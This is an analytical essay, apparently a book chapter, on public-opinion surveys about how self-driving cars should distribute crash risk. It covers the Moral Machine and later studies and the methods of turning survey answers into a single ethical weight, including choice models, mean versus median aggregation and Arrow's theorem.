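The eight-country survey found the same general pattern, and how people weighed the probability of an accident against its severity differed little between countries. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with views on the ethics of unavoidable crashes, which varied more between regions in the Moral Machine, a worldwide online experiment. They call their finding a global consensus, but people within each country could still disagree a lot even though the averages are similar.

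### Five workers against one

An American study, *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), offers a better test of whether people care about equality, although its purpose was to find out whether people judge risky situations differently from ones with certain outcomes. Krügel's 2024 dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, which has the same title as the German survey, gives the main results for the American study's 1,011 participants.

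In one part of the study, participants considered a runaway trolley heading for five people. Diverting it would kill one other person. When the five were certain to die, 92% favoured diverting it. When the five had a 1% chance of escape, 91% did. Support fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, but 49% still favoured diverting the trolley when the chance was 80%.

Another part of the study described an empty self-driving car at a point where the road narrows, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The car had a 1% chance of hitting the single worker if it passed on that side. The chance of hitting the five if it passed on theirs was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%, depending on the version. When both risks were 1%, 90% of participants wanted the single worker to bear the risk. As the risk to the five fell, the answers changed in nearly the same way as in the trolley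 cases. Making all the probabilities a hundred times smaller made almost no difference, so people were responding to the relative size of the two risks.

In the last version, the total risk is the same either way, because five workers at 0.2% each and one worker at 1% both come to 0.01 expected deaths. But putting a 1% risk on one person is less equal than putting 0.2% on each of five, so anyone who gave equality any weight should have sent the car past the five. Going by the trolley figure, about half sent it past the one worker instead.

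No weight in the previous section's formula favors that choice. A weight of zero on equality ranks the two options equally, and any higher weight favors passing the five. Participants may have been guarding against five deaths at once, a worst case for a group that none of the three principles covers. Or they may only have noticed that five is more than one. Either way, fitting the formula to their answers would suggest that they were indifferent to equality, when they may have been thinking about something else.

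### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found a different kind of conflict in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In six online surveys of Americans, they described a car that could save pedestrians only by swerving and killing its passengers. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. It was weaker but persisted when participants pictured themselves or a relative in the car.

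Participants wanted other people to have cars that would sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected them no matter who else was harmed. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the arrival of safer cars.

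Krügel and Uhl conclude from their 2025 survey that this dilemma disappears in everyday traffic in all eight countries. The German results point to a possible reason, which is that people find it easier to accept a slightly higher chance of a very unlikely crash than to accept certain death. Krügel and Uhl compare this to someone who will enter a burning building to save a child if there is a fair chance of coming out alive. But respondents in the German survey said where the car should drive, while Bonnefon and colleagues found the gap when people considered which car to buy. Their participants also approved of sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car. A respondent could therefore move the slider generously and still buy a car that protects its occupants more. To show that the dilemma has gone, researchers would have to offer people two cars that distribute everyday risk slightly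 differently and ask which one they would pay for.

Other studies suggest that the answer depends on how the danger is described. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked participants in four experiments to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choice. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) also used dilemmas, but found participants surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. So certain death alone can't explain the gap between approving of a car that would sacrifice its driver and buying one.

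### Letting chance decide

*Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rafiee, 2025) surveyed Australians about six crashes and, unlike the other surveys, let them tell the car to choose at random among the outcomes that were morally and legally defensible. Each crash came with a note on the legal position, such as who had the right of way.

Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six cases. In the exception, a car was about to hit a pallet that had fallen from a truck. It could let its passenger die, swerve and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or swerve and badly injure, but not kill, one in full protective gear. Most respondents chose the protected motorcyclist. Goodall thought many people would find it unfair to target the helmet-wearer in a very similar case, but most respondents here accepted it when the alternative was a death.

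When Rafiee set the random option aside, respondents tended to protect whoever had done nothing wrong. In one crash scenario, five pedestrians were crossing illegally, and the car could spare them only by hitting a cyclist. Respondents preferred to spare the cyclist, even though this made the total risk much higher. Rafiee concludes that the answers fit a morality of duties and rules better than one of minimising harm.

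The evidence is weaker than in the German case. Rafiee recruited adults through an online survey platform and calls the sample representative because the Australian population is diverse, but a diverse population doesn't make a sample representative. The paper also omits the detailed statistics for reasons of length, so "most popular" could mean anything from a narrow lead to a very large one. And since the six crashes mostly have fixed outcomes, the survey does not measure how much extra risk to one person respondents think is worth accepting to protect another.

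Choosing at random can equalize risk. When one passenger and one bystander are in danger and the car tosses a coin, each has a 50% risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if the car had picked one of them. With five people against one, a coin toss still gives everyone a 50% risk, but the expected number of deaths is three, compared with one if the car hits the person who is alone.

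### From answers to a weight

Using the plain-sum formula from the previous section, we can infer an upper limit on w, the weight on equality, from a German respondent's move. If an empty self-driving car starts in the middle, with five people on one side and one on the other, a tiny move towards the single person lowers the risk to each of the five by a small amount and raises the risk to the single person by the same amount. Total risk falls by four of these amounts. Inequality rises by ten, because the gap between the single person and each of the five grows by two. The move lowers the cost only if 4(1 − w) is greater than 10w, so w must be below 2/7, or about 0.29. The table gives this upper limit for each imbalance, together with the average position from the survey's trend line.

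| People in the two cars | Average position (middle = 50) | Ceiling on w, plain sums | Ceiling on w, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 1 | 57 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 and 1 | 59 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 1 | 61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The average respondent moved the car even at two against one, so a single weight that fits all four rows must be below 0.20 under either formula. If designers wanted the car to follow German opinion in scenes like this one, this limit would rule out the equal weights that Poszler and colleagues used as placeholders.

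Finding the weight within that range is harder because it depends on how steeply the risk rises. Suppose the risk from a neighbour doubles with every 20 positions the car moves towards it, and halves with every 20 it moves away. At five against one, a car that minimised only total risk would then move about 23 positions from the middle, and the observed average of 11 implies a w of about 0.15. If the risk doubles every 10 positions instead, the same average implies a w of about 0.01. Krügel and Uhl drew their risk curve themselves, so they could calculate w exactly.

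They would still describe an average. For the first curve, half the respondents could have left the car in the middle while the other half moved it 23 positions, and the mean would be about the same. In that case, a weight of 0.15 would not represent any respondent's preference.

The Australian answers suggest the opposite. If the six people in the crash with the illegal crossing were all sure to die when hit, the plain-sum formula would prefer a coin toss to hitting the cyclist only when w is above 2/7, which is exactly the German ceiling for five against one. This does not necessarily mean that Australians are more egalitarian than Germans. The pedestrians had broken the law, the deaths were close to certain, and respondents may have picked the random option because they did not want to choose. Each of these could have affected the answers, and the formula does not separate their effects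 from a concern for equal risk.

A weight from the German survey also reflects only one source of conflict between total risk and equality, an unequal number of people on each side. With one person on each side, the middle is best for both, so respondents never faced a choice like the one between Anna and Ben, where the numbers are equal but the road makes total risk lower if one of them bears more of it. They also never faced the ordinary case of a cyclist who would be badly hurt in a collision that would barely hurt the driver. A designer who applies their answers to these cases assumes that people who give up some equality to protect five others would give it up just as readily to protect one.

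## How the answers change with the question

The largest survey of opinion about self-driving cars asked people who should die in a crash, but did not include an option to treat both sides equally. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in 2016 as a public website called the Moral Machine. In 2018, Edmond Awad and his colleagues published results covering about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

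Anyone who wants to base a rule on such answers needs them to remain consistent when the wording changes. Several researchers have since asked the Moral Machine's questions in other forms, and some of the answers remained consistent while others reversed.

### Thirteen crashes

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) explain in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that each visitor to the website saw drawings of 13 crashes and chose one of two outcomes for each. In a typical case, the car would kill a child if it stayed on course and two women if it swerved. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and law-abiding or jaywalking. The ninth factor was whether the car had to swerve. Every crash involved at least two factors, and the website's team used statistics to work out how much each factor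 counted.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" reports each preference as a gap between two probabilities. The gap for group size was 0.51, which means visitors to its website were 51 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one. Because they had to save one side or the other, they spared the larger group about three times in four. Only the preference for people over pets was stronger, at 0.58, and the preference for the young over the old was slightly weaker, at 0.49. The gap was 0.35 both for law-abiding pedestrians and for people of high status. It was much smaller for fit people (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians over passengers (0.10). The gap for staying on course rather than swerving was 0.06, which means visitors chose to stay on course about 53 times in 100.

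The team sorted countries into a Western cluster (North America and many European countries), an Eastern cluster (many countries in the Far East) and a Southern cluster (Latin America and countries with French influence). The clusters differed to some extent on all nine factors. People in the Eastern cluster, for example, gave much less weight to sparing the young. The preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and his co-authors concluded that policymakers should at least know about such differences, even if they don't act on them.

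### A way to refuse

The website made people choose between saving a man and saving a woman even if they thought a car should ignore sex, and it counted that choice like any other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format had produced some of the preferences. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked about general policy, one factor at a time, such as whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. A randomly chosen half of the participants could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally.

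In one study, 96.1% of participants who had to pick a side saved the children. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% did so and 22.2% saved the children. On gender, 87.7% of the first group saved women, while 97.9% of the second wanted men and women treated equally. Support for saving the higher-status person was 79.7% in the first group and 12.7% in the second. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the format must have caused most of these differences. The figures come from *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair that uses the study.

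Bigman and Gray use race, which the Moral Machine left out, to illustrate the problem. If researchers forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might well reveal a bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars.

Their results raise another difficulty, which they do not discuss. They say that their two-option answers closely match the Moral Machine's, but the answers match only in direction, not in size. The Moral Machine's gap of 0.12 means that its visitors spared women in about 56% of choices, compared with 87.7% in the new survey. One likely reason is that a weak preference is enough to decide a question about gender alone, but is easily outweighed when the victims also differ in other ways. A large majority can therefore hold a very weak preference. For a designer setting a weight, the strength of a preference matters more than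 the size of the majority, and a yes-or-no question about policy doesn't measure strength.

The wording of the third answer also increased support for it. The first two options mentioned killing, but "treat equally" did not, so some participants may have thought it would save everyone. Bigman and Gray ran a second survey of 843 Americans in which the third answer had the car "decide who to kill and who to save without considering" the feature in question. Support for equal treatment of young and old dropped from 77.3% to 61.1%, but support remained very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). A majority (53.1%) preferred to spare the law-abiding rather than ignore whether people were obeying the law.

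In a third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age and status, and 89.9% of respondents rejected it.

### A table with its figures reversed

The number of people matters most for the conflict between equal risk and lowest total risk, but scholars disagree about what Bigman and Gray found on this point. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in the second survey preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. They suggest that the preference for protecting the larger group may be the book's most important finding. Hölzer objects that these two figures are reversed in the supplementary table. If he were right, the book would lose a central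 piece of evidence.

Hölzer reads the table correctly, but its figures for this question were accidentally reversed, and the majority actually wanted to save more lives. Paulo and colleagues explain the mistake in a note to their 2024 chapter and say that Bigman confirmed it to them privately.

A private confirmation is weak evidence for such an important figure, but the published article also supports it. In the first survey, 60.0% preferred to save more lives and 39.7% chose equality. Bigman and Gray write that the second survey's results differed substantially from these only on obeying the law. They could hardly have written that if support for equality on numbers had risen from 39.7% to 81.6%. A drop to 17.9% also makes sense, because the new wording made the equality answer less attractive on other questions too.

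The correction settles which side had the majority, but support for saving more lives still differs by about 22 percentage points between the two surveys. The wording may not account for all of that difference, because the samples were also different. Even so, a designer copying public opinion would get a noticeably different result from each survey.

### The Moral Machine team replies

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences can change what they find. They defend their format because it shows how much each factor counts when a choice involves several. They argue that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in all their choices, and that if millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the factors. The researchers concede that visitors could not state such a view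 directly.

They make the same criticism of Bigman and Gray's own wording. Equal treatment could just as accurately be described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. The milder change in the second survey had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The team also published results from a part of the website they had not used before. After judging the crashes, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant treating them equally. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving the team settings from 585,531 users. Most of the strong preferences remained, with visitors still favouring people over pets, larger groups, the young, and pedestrians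 who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving, the most common setting was the middle. Visitors had favoured high-status people in the crashes, but with the sliders they asked for equal treatment regardless of status.

The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each one started at a position the website had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Moving it to the middle meant going back on those choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest in the 2024 chapter that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. This reluctance could explain why the preference for the young persisted here but not in Bigman and Gray's surveys, where participants had no earlier answers to contradict. But it also makes the result on status more convincing, because visitors corrected themselves despite it.

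### What respondents mean by equal treatment

A car that must hit either a man or a woman cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally until someone specifies what it should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that what people want should be called "impartiality", in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, rather than "equality". A choice is impartial if a particular consideration, such as the victims' sex, has no influence on it. This rules out deciding by sex, but the car still needs a rule for choosing whom to hit.

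They tested three such rules. The car could take no action and hit whoever was already in its path, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. On 27 November 2023, they presented nine cases to 102 people recruited online, with an average age of 37 and almost equal numbers of men and women. In each case, a car with faulty brakes had to kill one of two people. The pairs were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Participants saw each pair three times, in random order. Each time, the first two options were to kill one person or the other, and the third was one of the three rules.

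Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. The share was 76% when impartiality meant inaction, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. How the victims differed mattered more than which of these rules applied. Participants were impartial in 90% of cases where the victims differed in gender and 74% where they differed in status, but in only 41% where they differed in age. In the other 59% of the age cases, they saved the child.

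The table sets the results on four questions beside each other.

| Question | Moral Machine gap | Equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second survey | Most common slider setting | Impartial answers in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | 0.51 | 17.9% | favours more lives | not asked |
| Young or old | 0.49 | 61.1% | favours the young | 41% |
| High or low status | 0.35 | 84.7% | equal | 74% |
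| Women or men | 0.12 | 92.6% | equal | 90% |

The small sample probably doesn't explain the low figure for age. With 102 people, the margin of error could be as much as ten points either way, which would still leave the figure well below 61.1%. Paulo and colleagues think the difference in wording may explain the low figure. Bigman and Gray asked participants directly whether cars should disregard age, whereas the new study showed participants what disregarding age would involve. Many people may like the principle until they picture a coin toss that could kill a child. If so, researchers have to judge which answer reflects what people really want, because they can't determine it from the numbers.

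The ranking of the three rules is less secure. No participant had to choose between inaction and random choice, because each question offered only one of them. The study shows which rule drew more people away from picking a victim, but a direct comparison might give a different ranking. Participants also read a note telling them to watch for small differences between the options, which may have encouraged them to change their answers between versions. Alternation, as the questions described it, was also not fully impartial, because a car has to distinguish doctors from homeless people to alternate between running them over.

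These results matter for the equality principle because impartiality is different from equal risk. If the car stays on course, the person in its path faces certain death and the other person faces no danger. A coin toss equalises their risks without raising the expected number of deaths, so the equality principle favours it even if the principle has little weight. Paulo and colleagues accept that inaction gives the two people neither the same outcome nor the same chance, yet it was still the most popular rule. A designer who read votes for "equality" as votes for equal risk would misunderstand many of these participants. The Australians in Rafiee's survey who wanted the car to choose at random may also have wanted impartiality rather than a lottery.

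When the question is about numbers of people, the word "equal" is even harder to interpret. Someone who thinks every life counts the same has a reason to save the larger group, but also a reason to tick "treat equally". Others may have meant that the car should toss a coin. A coin toss would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone says they want. Paulo and colleagues point out in the 2024 chapter that many of those people might have changed their minds if researchers had spelled this out.

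Even a popular rule can fail outside the cases where people approved of it. The 2025 study gives the example of a car heading for a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and doing nothing would kill both. Almost anyone would want the car to swerve. It could first rule out the option that kills two people and then choose at random between the other two, but nobody in the study voted on that combination.

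### Certainty, roles and volunteers

In all these surveys people knew exactly who would die. According to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians*, Moral Machine participants could be completely certain of the characters' physical condition and chances of death, but a car often could not. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them, so nobody can build a car that acts on a preference for saving doctors. The preference for larger groups is more useful, but a real car would often have to guess the number of people. Certainty also changes answers. Fewer of Krügel and Uhl's American participants favoured sacrificing one person as the other five became more likely to escape.

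Paulo and Kirchmair defend simplified cases on the grounds that they isolate one moral question, which details from real traffic might obscure. The 2024 chapter adds that a single answer to a strange case may mean little, but if people respond differently to two cases that differ in only one respect, that difference probably matters to them. This is a good reason to take the effect of numbers seriously, but it doesn't tell a designer how much extra risk people would let one cyclist bear to protect a larger group.

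People may also answer differently depending on the role they are given in the scenario. The 2025 study told participants to decide how to program the car. *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2025), which examined how the perspective available to people affects their judgments, begins one case by making the respondent the sole passenger, with ten pedestrians suddenly ahead. A passenger has a reason for self-protection that an imaginary programmer lacks. This reason seems to affect people's answers, since those Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to ride in one. Krügel and Uhl found no clear effect of this kind when the danger was small.

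We should not average such differences away as if they were errors. A traffic rule applies to both passengers and pedestrians, so a survey that asks everyone to imagine being the passenger records only one side of the dispute. Researchers could instead tell respondents that they might be anyone in the crash, the position from which Leben argued for the worst-off principle. That would be fairer, but it builds a view about fairness into the question, and people who reject that view could reject the results.

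The results also depend on who takes part. The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers who had heard of the website and wanted to try it. Their very large number makes the average precise, but it doesn't make them typical. Hölzer points out that the experiment has no African cluster because too few people in African countries took part. Bigman and Gray's first sample was far smaller but closer to the populations it was meant to describe. Even so, they had to relax their age limits to fill it, which left older people slightly under-represented, and they excluded 647 participants for failing attention checks. Their other two surveys used volunteers from an online marketplace for small tasks. None of these samples could show what people want in a country that is mostly poor or rural.

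### Would better surveys help?

People may have stable preferences even if their answers change with the question, because the questions may have been bad. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure different aspects of one stable set of preferences, or whether people's preferences are fragmented and inconsistent because they have not yet settled.

Better questions clearly improved the evidence on status. Responses to the Moral Machine's crash scenarios suggested that people wanted cars to protect those of high status. Most people rejected that preference whether they were given an equality option, a slider or three explicit rules, and the Moral Machine team accepts the correction. The results on gender are just as consistent. A designer could reasonably conclude that the public, at least in the countries surveyed, doesn't want a car to use status or gender.

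When deaths are certain, most people favour the larger group in every version of the question, but the majority ranges from 60% to over 99%. That range is too wide to determine how much weight a machine should give to the number of people in each group.

Age is the hardest case for the defenders of better surveys. Adding the equality option turned an overwhelming preference for children into a majority for equal treatment. The 2025 study, which was designed to make that option clearer, then found a majority for children again. This left the question unsettled. More research with larger samples might still settle it, especially if researchers asked the same people both versions and then told them that their answers conflicted. People with a settled view would presumably know which answer to give up.

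Interviews can explain such changes, but surveys that record only choices can't. In 2025, Milford and co-authors interviewed 46 experts and recorded why they kept or changed their opinions. These reasons help distinguish people who misread a case from people who reconsidered it. But 46 experts can't represent the public, and wording may affect their answers despite their training. The 2024 chapter cites work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence of a level of philosophical expertise that makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order and framing of cases.

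Even a perfect survey would become outdated. Paulo and colleagues expect opinions to change as self-driving cars become normal. People who now compare these cars with error-prone human drivers may be grateful for any improvement, but once most cars drive themselves, the remaining crashes will stand out more. Rules that people accept while most drivers are still human might seem unacceptable ten years later, so whoever sets the weights would have to repeat the survey.

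## Turning many opinions into one setting

A survey gives researchers thousands of separate answers, but a car that balances equality against total risk needs a single weight for the two. Researchers first have to work out what weight would explain each choice, and then combine the differing weights into one. Both steps involve decisions that can change which manoeuvre the car makes.

### Inferring a weight from choices

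A choice model infers weights from the options people pick. It scores each option by multiplying its features by unknown coefficients and adding up the results. It assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is bigger. In the most common version, the logit model, the chance that someone picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

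Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make people's actual answers most likely.

Suppose researchers asked about many junctions like Anna and Ben's and found that the answers were best fitted by coefficients of −50 for total risk and −10 for inequality (both numbers are invented). Manoeuvre P, with a total risk of 0.20 and no inequality, scores −10. Manoeuvre Q, with a total risk of 0.16 and an inequality of 0.14, scores −9.4. The model therefore predicts that about 65% of people will choose Q. The weight on equality is 10 out of 60, or about 0.17, which is below the threshold of 0.22, so the car chooses Q as well. Doubling both coefficients would leave the weight unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio, but would raise the predicted share choosing Q to 77%, because larger coefficients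 mean that people choose more consistently.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* to build an Ethical Goal Function, a formula for scoring a self-driving car's options. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students aged 18 to 24, and excluded two after attention checks. Only 8% travelled mainly by car, whereas most of Krügel and Uhl's German respondents drove at least twice a week.

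Each participant chose 24 times between two actions by a car, and could reject both. The descriptions covered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had lived, legality and environmental harm. They did not cover the number of people in danger or how equally those people shared the risk, so the study demonstrates the method but does not provide a weight for equality.

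Gros and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for cases of serious injury or death and another for milder cases. The table shows how much some changes lower an option's score in the serious cases.

| Change | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| The victim dies instead of being seriously injured | 1.15 |
| Psychological harm is severe instead of moderate | 0.55 |
| The victim is not responsible for the danger, instead of fully responsible | 1.90 |
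| The victim has lived part of a life instead of nearly all of it | 1.77 |
| The car's action severely breaks the law instead of complying with it | 1.87 |
| Environmental harm is high instead of minimal | 0.60 |

On these figures, a severe legal violation is worse than turning a serious injury into a death, so a car that used them would kill someone lawfully rather than commit a severe violation and seriously injure the same person. It is hard to believe that the participants wanted this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count and 21% said that legality never should. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate the attributes' effects, and Gros and colleagues later removed or merged several of them. A designer who copied the first set into a car might not notice the problem without working through a case like this one.

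The most important rule in the formula is that if one option involves at most a minor injury and the other involves serious injury or death, the car takes the milder option regardless of the coefficients. Gros and colleagues adopted this rule because physical harm had dominated people's choices in a pilot study. They did not test it in the main study. They never put mild and serious harm in the same question, because they expected participants to ignore everything else.

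To test the coefficients, they simplified the model, fitted it to four-fifths of the answers and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted all the answers. The predictions were right 63.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement between participants may explain many of the errors. If 65% of people choose one option in a typical question, even a perfect model of the group can't predict individual answers correctly more than 65% of the time. The participants' agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

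Researchers can also ask people for weights directly. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljevic, List and colleagues, 2021), 19 experts assigned points to 13 harms and eight benefits of introducing self-driving cars. Most of the experts distributed their points similarly, but they had discussed the list at length in a workshop, and most of them co-wrote the paper. Direct weights are easy to read, but they are only useful if the people giving them understand how each point affects the formula's result.

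Gros and colleagues propose to keep revising their coefficients through a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. People would watch simulated decisions, learn which attributes had determined them and say whether they agreed. Designers would then revise the formula within legal limits, and would continue to do so once the cars were on the road. This could well expose the odd weight on legality, but it would give designers no way to decide what to do when half the viewers approve of a decision and half object.

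### Mean or median

Suppose researchers have estimated everyone's preferred weight on equality, and 55% of the public want 0.1 while 45% want 0.6. The median, the middle value when all the answers are put in order, is 0.1. The mean is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.325. The threshold at Anna and Ben's junction is 0.22, so a car set to the median chooses Q and a car set to the mean chooses P. Ben's risk is therefore 0.15 with the median and 0.10 with the mean, even though the public's opinions are the same.

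There is a strong democratic argument for the median. If there is only one weight to set, and each person prefers settings nearer their own, no other setting can beat the median in a majority vote. Economists call this the median voter theorem. If someone proposes a higher weight, everyone whose preferred weight is at or below the median will prefer the median, and these people make up at least half the public. The same reasoning applies to a lower weight. In the example, 0.325 would lose to 0.1 by 55% to 45%.

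With the median, however, the 45% lose at every junction where the two groups disagree. This would still be true if they wanted a weight of 0.9, because the median does not depend on how far their preferred weight is from the majority's. With the mean, they get their way at junctions where the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.325, and the majority gets its way where the threshold is between 0.325 and 0.6. If thresholds are spread evenly across that range, the minority gets its way in 45% of the disputed cases, which equals its share of the population.

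But people can pull the mean towards their own view by exaggerating. If the 45% claim to want a weight of 1, the mean rises to 0.505. If the majority responds by claiming to want 0, it falls to 0.45. Nobody can move the median this way, because someone who wants more than the median doesn't raise it by asking for even more. Respondents to an anonymous survey may have little reason to exaggerate, but cycling groups and carmakers who know that their answers will set the weight have plenty of reason to.

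Averaging becomes less fair to minorities when people disagree about many weights at once. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) represent each person's weights as an arrow whose direction determines how that person ranks outcomes. They average the arrows of a majority and a minority whose members agree among themselves. As the angle between the two groups' arrows widens, the groups disagree more often and the minority's influence falls further below its share of the population. On the paper's assumptions, a minority of 25% wins about 20% of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles, and about 9% when the angle is 150 degrees.

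This gets worse when people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a false answer that makes the average match what it wants. Sometimes the majority and minority never settle on their answers, because one of them can always gain by changing. Whenever they do settle, the majority wins every disputed case. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in this model, but it lets the majority win every disputed case even when everyone is honest.

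A third method is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody then has a reason to lie, and the minority's chance of getting its way equals its share of the population. In the example with 55% and 45%, a single draw would give every car a weight of either 0.1 or 0.6. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

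### When majorities run in a circle

The median's advantage depends on having a single weight. Suppose instead that three groups of equal size vote on which principle should come first.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off |
| 2 | Equality | Worst-off | Total risk |
| 3 | Worst-off | Total risk | Equality |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer total risk to equality, groups 1 and 2 prefer equality to worst-off, and groups 2 and 3 prefer worst-off to total risk. Every principle therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each group's ranking is consistent. If the groups vote on two principles and then put the winner against the remaining one, the remaining one always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

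Compromise doesn't solve this. The Munich planner uses three weights that can add up to 1, so the groups can vote on combinations of them. Suppose each group wants all the weight on its first choice and prefers combinations closer to that, as measured by straight-line distance. The combinations below list the weights in the order total risk, equality, worst-off. Equal weights of one-third each lose to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is closer to what groups 1 and 2 want. That combination loses to (0.6, 0, 0.4), which groups 1 and 3 prefer. But groups 2 and 3 prefer equal weights to (0.6, 0, 0.4), so the vote returns to where it started.

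The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
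- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem applies if designers ask people to rank the three principles, or three manoeuvres, and allow any ranking. It doesn't apply to a choice between P and Q alone, because majority voting meets the conditions when there are only two options. It also doesn't apply to a single weight when everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite, since this rules out the combinations of rankings that produce circles. Averaging weights falls outside the theorem too, because weights reflect how much people care as well as how they rank things. Designers can still use public preferences, but if they work from rankings of three or more options, they have to give up one of the conditions.

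### Letting models of voters decide

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) designed a system that uses models of people to decide what a car should do in a crash. They drew on about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

Researchers first collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They then fit a choice model to each person's answers, with a coefficient for each of 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. Next they average the 1.3 million models into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to run them all separately. If the car has no technical way of avoiding a dilemma and no legal rule settles what to do, it uses the averaged model to score the outcomes still available and picks the one with the highest score.

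Despite the system's name, the car doesn't hold a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to, because every common voting rule would place the highest-scoring outcome first or tied for first. In the averaged model, for any ranking that places this outcome above another, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with the two outcomes swapped. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support, must therefore place it first or tied for first.

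The averaged model also avoids an inconsistency in the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Under the Borda count, removing losing options can change the winner. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five outcomes in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place and none for last, x beats y by 6 to 5 for each pair of voters. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 to 2, although no voter has changed their mind. A car that followed such a rule could swerve towards a different person because a path it would never have taken was blocked. In the averaged model, an outcome's score does not depend on which alternatives are available.

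This consistency comes from the averaging. Majority votes among the three groups in the table above would still form a cycle, but the system replaces the groups with one imaginary average voter, whose preferences cannot form one. Like the mean of 0.325, that voter's choice may be one that most real voters oppose. Feffer and colleagues directed their criticism of averaging at this system.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas. It picked the same outcome as a Borda count based on the separate models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging the models therefore changes few results, but the test did not measure whether the models match the people. That is harder to check because nobody knows what those 1.3 million people would have decided together.

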